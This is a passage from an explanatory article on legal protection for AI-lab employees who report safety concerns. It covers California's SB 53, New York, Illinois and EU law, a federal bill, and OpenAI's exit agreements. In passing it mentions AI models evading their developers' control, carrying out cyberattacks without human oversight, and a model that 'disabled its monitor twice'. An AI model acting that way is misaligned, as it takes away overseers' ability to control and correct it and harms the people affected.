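| Legislator | The law protects testimony to an official hearing or inquiry; a private talk is less certain | Sworn or public testimony under a real name |
| Lawyer or support group | A lawyer must normally keep the conversation secret; a support group may not be able to | Nothing, unless the employee goes further |
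| Signed public statement | Little specific protection, though the risk is low if it reveals nothing confidential | Who signed, and what they were willing to assert |
| Unnamed talk with a reporter | Little protection if the employer identifies the source | The claim, but not how the source knows |

The order is approximate. Talking to one's own lawyer is at least as safe as going to a regulator, and most people should do it first, but it doesn't bring the concern to anyone who can act on it. Speaking to a reporter comes last because anonymity gives a source no defence if the company identifies them. OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and California's AI law doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may safely tell.

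The public learns the least from the best-protected route. Under SB 53, newspapers can't use California's public-records law to obtain an employee's report. The Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor or another agency after considering any risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual summary of such reports, with names removed. The summary should give outsiders their first official count, but it may contain little detail if only a few people have reported anything.

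### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects different employees depending on what they report. California's older whistleblower law already forbade retaliation against any employee who reported a suspected breach of the law, but SB 53 widened what employees can report by giving labs many new duties. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

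The engineer might therefore have a case without showing that anyone is in danger. If the lab's framework promises monitoring that the failed model doesn't have, any employee may report the suspected breach to the Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this wider range of reportable breaches the law's main success.

A smaller group, which SB 53 calls "covered employees", can also report dangers even when no law has been broken. These are the employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that, because of a catastrophic risk, the company's work is a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety.

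The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
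- by evading the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this test could be to apply. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government body, and they think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but a covered employee would also have needed good reason to expect more than $1 billion of damage from one incident. Few people could estimate that in advance. To be protected, an employee who expected a serious but smaller break-in would have had to find a breach of the law to report instead.

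The Institute for Law & AI lists other odd results. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents might too. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful oversight.

It is also unclear who is covered. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one would include only specialists in catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, and an employee would not want that decided in their own case.

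A covered employee who sues for retaliation need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief during the case and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much in under 11 minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from lawsuits and bad publicity.

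SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, which OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who sincerely reported a concern on weak grounds could therefore be identified by mistake, face retaliation, and have no claim under this part of the law.

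### How the protection became narrower

The bill originally protected more people. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the 2 September 2025 version, describes protections for "employees and contractors". The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that, by 5 September, amendments had limited the new protection to covered employees. Contractors often do safety testing at AI labs, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

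Nobody has given a full public account of who asked for the change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely.

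The newspaper's criticism of who lost protection is sound, but it overstates the limits on what employees can report. It concluded that SB 53 doesn't protect most warnings made before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that list mainly determines who counts as a covered employee. The section on protected reports covers a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, so nobody has to be hurt first. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage would follow. The law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof, although that distinction may not reassure an employee without a lawyer.

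The high threshold was already in the analysis of 2 September, which described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Even then, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the definition was too vague and left too much to the "subjective interpretation" of whistleblowers and regulators. Critics on that side thought it covered too many hypothetical dangers, while those on the other side thought it excluded too many real ones.

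*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert panel, named whistleblower protections as a key way to make the industry more transparent. In a passage quoted in the legislative analysis, the report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting reports of conduct that is risky but legal. SB 53 protects such reports, but only when they come from covered employees and concern catastrophic risks.

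### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The engineer would have a simpler case in New York. The state passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it relies on an existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers an employee who reasonably believes a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that the labour law also covers contractors, and that a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough.

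Similarly, since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, as well as reports of broken laws. Those laws now include the state's audit law, SB 315. Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 inspired the AI frameworks of both New York and Illinois. However, the two states' older laws go further than SB 53 on whistleblowing.

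In the European Union, anyone with a professional connection to an AI company can report a suspected breach of the AI Act through an online tool that the AI Office launched in November 2025. The office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. On 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to extend its legal protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

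The directive covers contractors and former staff, and protects relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that both members of a couple in San Francisco often work in AI, so protecting relatives could matter there too. The directive can also protect a person who goes public, if earlier reports have failed or the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects reports of illegal conduct, so a European employee worried about something dangerous but legal may have less protection than one in New York. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but might struggle to use European law against an American employer.

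### The federal bill and the defence bill

No U.S. federal law specifically protects people who warn about AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, would protect employees who report a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security.

The wording is close to California's, but the bill doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic. An employee who feared a break-in costing $5 million could use the federal test but would probably fail SB 53's. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase for government employees for decades and courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. The words "substantial and specific" still exclude some worries. "This technology is moving too fast" probably isn't specific enough, but "this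 model disabled its monitor twice last week and we are about to give it access to customer systems" probably is.

According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department failed to act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and a company couldn't make staff sign these rights away.

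The same page records no progress on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress acts, because bills don't carry over from one Congress to the next. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their new version also covers contractors.

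That had not become law by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in a text dated 8 December. It includes measures on forests and water projects, so an AI whistleblower section would not be unusual in it, but negotiators often drop amendments before the final vote. The enacted defence law would be the place to check later, because the original bill's page could still show it in committee even if its contents had passed. Protections could also pass through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which was published in June as a discussion draft with its own section on retaliation.

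The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. The worry has some basis, because a researcher who explains why a model is dangerous may have to describe how the lab trained it, and competitors would pay a great deal for that information.

But the objection applies much more to public disclosure than to confidential reports. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public-records requests, and federal trade-secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a secret solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The remaining gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no law, where the new bills would help most. Legislators could meet most of the objection by protecting confidential reports to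 agencies that can keep secrets and setting stricter conditions for going public. In July 2026, AIWI proposed that the federal bill protect public disclosure only where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the open letters

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement was also secret. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI that February, later told a Senate hearing that a person who signed could not "tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement". Outsiders could therefore wrongly assume that a former employee who said nothing had no complaints.

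After Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and the press covered the agreements, OpenAI dropped the policy. Whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate. Unlike most claims about life inside a lab, this one was easy to verify because former staff had copies of the agreements.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to give up such agreements, set up anonymous channels, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously,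 including four who still worked at OpenAI.

Some of what they asked for now exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies, and SB 53 requires an anonymous channel. The problem of shares is only partly solved. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal bills would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but wouldn't punish a company just for imposing one. An employee who doesn't know the agreement is unenforceable may still obey it.

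The SEC dealt with the same problem in finance through Rule 21F-17, which makes imposing a silencing agreement an offence in itself. One case in the 2024 fiscal year brought a penalty of $18 million. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, with explicit wording that treats taking back an employee's shares as retaliation. They also want to cover outside testers whom the labs don't pay, since a lab can cut off a tester's access after an unwelcome finding. One of the three, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, so the article and AIWI's proposals are not independent. The proposal about shares still seems hard to dispute, since so much of a lab employee's pay comes in shares.

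On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, whereas the earlier signers wanted the freedom to criticise their employers. Signing was also much safer for these employees than for the earlier 13, because no company could dismiss so many people without harming itself.

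The signatures show outsiders the minimum number of employees who are concerned, which the Axios story did not. But an employee may sign because they fear an accident next month, or because they think a slower pace would be wise in ten years. So the letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of development is common inside the labs, but it provides almost no evidence about any particular model.

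### A disputed dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

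Outsiders don't have the evidence to choose between these accounts. OpenAI holds the complaint and the record of any investigation, and has good reasons to keep personnel files private. The executive knows what she did but may not know why her superiors dismissed her. Both accounts could also be partly true. A company might receive a real complaint and pursue it more eagerly because the person had become inconvenient.

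When a safety executive is dismissed soon after raising an objection, the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be for most employees, who object less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she raises a serious objection in half of all months and that retaliation always comes within a month. An unrelated dismissal would have a 50 per cent chance of coming in the month after an objection, so the timing has a likelihood ratio of only 2. For an engineer who objects once in five years, an unrelated dismissal would follow the objection that closely about one time in 60, so the ratio is 60. Starting from a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, the timing alone would raise it to 33 per cent for the executive and 94 per cent for the engineer.

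The executive's objection may have been unusually forceful, which would make the timing more significant. Stronger evidence would include a message linking the dismissal to the objection, a sudden change in her performance reviews, or milder treatment of colleagues who faced similar complaints. She could get most of that only through a lawsuit, and even then a settlement or private arbitration might keep it from the public.

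SB 53's rules of evidence, written for this sort of dispute, put much of the burden on the company, but they might not have helped her. A worry about children using a product can be serious without involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that escapes control. Unless she had also reported a suspected breach of the law, California's whistleblower protections may not have applied to her.

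### Is it riskier to report internally first?

Some advisers think an employee should go to a regulator before telling the company anything. AIWI cites two figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays people whose information leads to successful cases. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, and 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Because of the retaliation figure, the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, urges great caution about internal channels.

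If both figures described the same group, the difference in risk would be striking. Imagine 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation. Of the 75 who reported internally first, 19 would have suffered it, or about 25 per cent. Of the 25 who went straight to the SEC, only one would have, or 4 per cent. Reporting internally first would then carry about 6.3 times the risk:

(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

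But the 75 per cent figure covers people whose tips succeeded, while the 95 per cent figure covers people who suffered retaliation, whether or not their tips succeeded. The calculation requires the share of *all* whistleblowers at risk of retaliation who had reported internally first, and a small change in that share changes the result a lot.

| Share of all whistleblowers who reported internally first | Apparent risk compared with going straight to the SEC |
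|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times |
| 85% | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | The same |

AIWI itself expects the share in AI to be at least 75 per cent. If it were 95 per cent, the retaliation figure would show no extra risk.

The SEC also rarely hears from people whose employers dealt with the problem. Suppose 1,000 employees report internally, 900 get a satisfactory answer, and the other 100 go to the SEC, 25 of them after suffering retaliation. The SEC would see a retaliation rate of 25 per cent, but the rate among everyone who reported internally would be 2.5 per cent. Someone deciding whether to report internally needs the second rate, which no AI lab publishes.

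Whistleblower law also differs between finance and AI. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC. That gave employees in finance a strong reason to report outside the company early. SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes a qualifying concern to a manager, so advice to report outside early may not suit an AI lab in California.

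Even without either figure, there is a good argument for caution. A company can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so reporting confidentially to a regulator protects against that, at least until investigators start asking questions. But it may delay a fix that a competent manager could have made in an afternoon.

The engineer in the example has already told the company, so that choice is no longer open. A dated note of what they reported, to whom, and what answer they got would be useful if a bad performance review followed. Copying confidential files to support the note could give the company a separate reason to dismiss the engineer, so that is also worth asking a lawyer about first.
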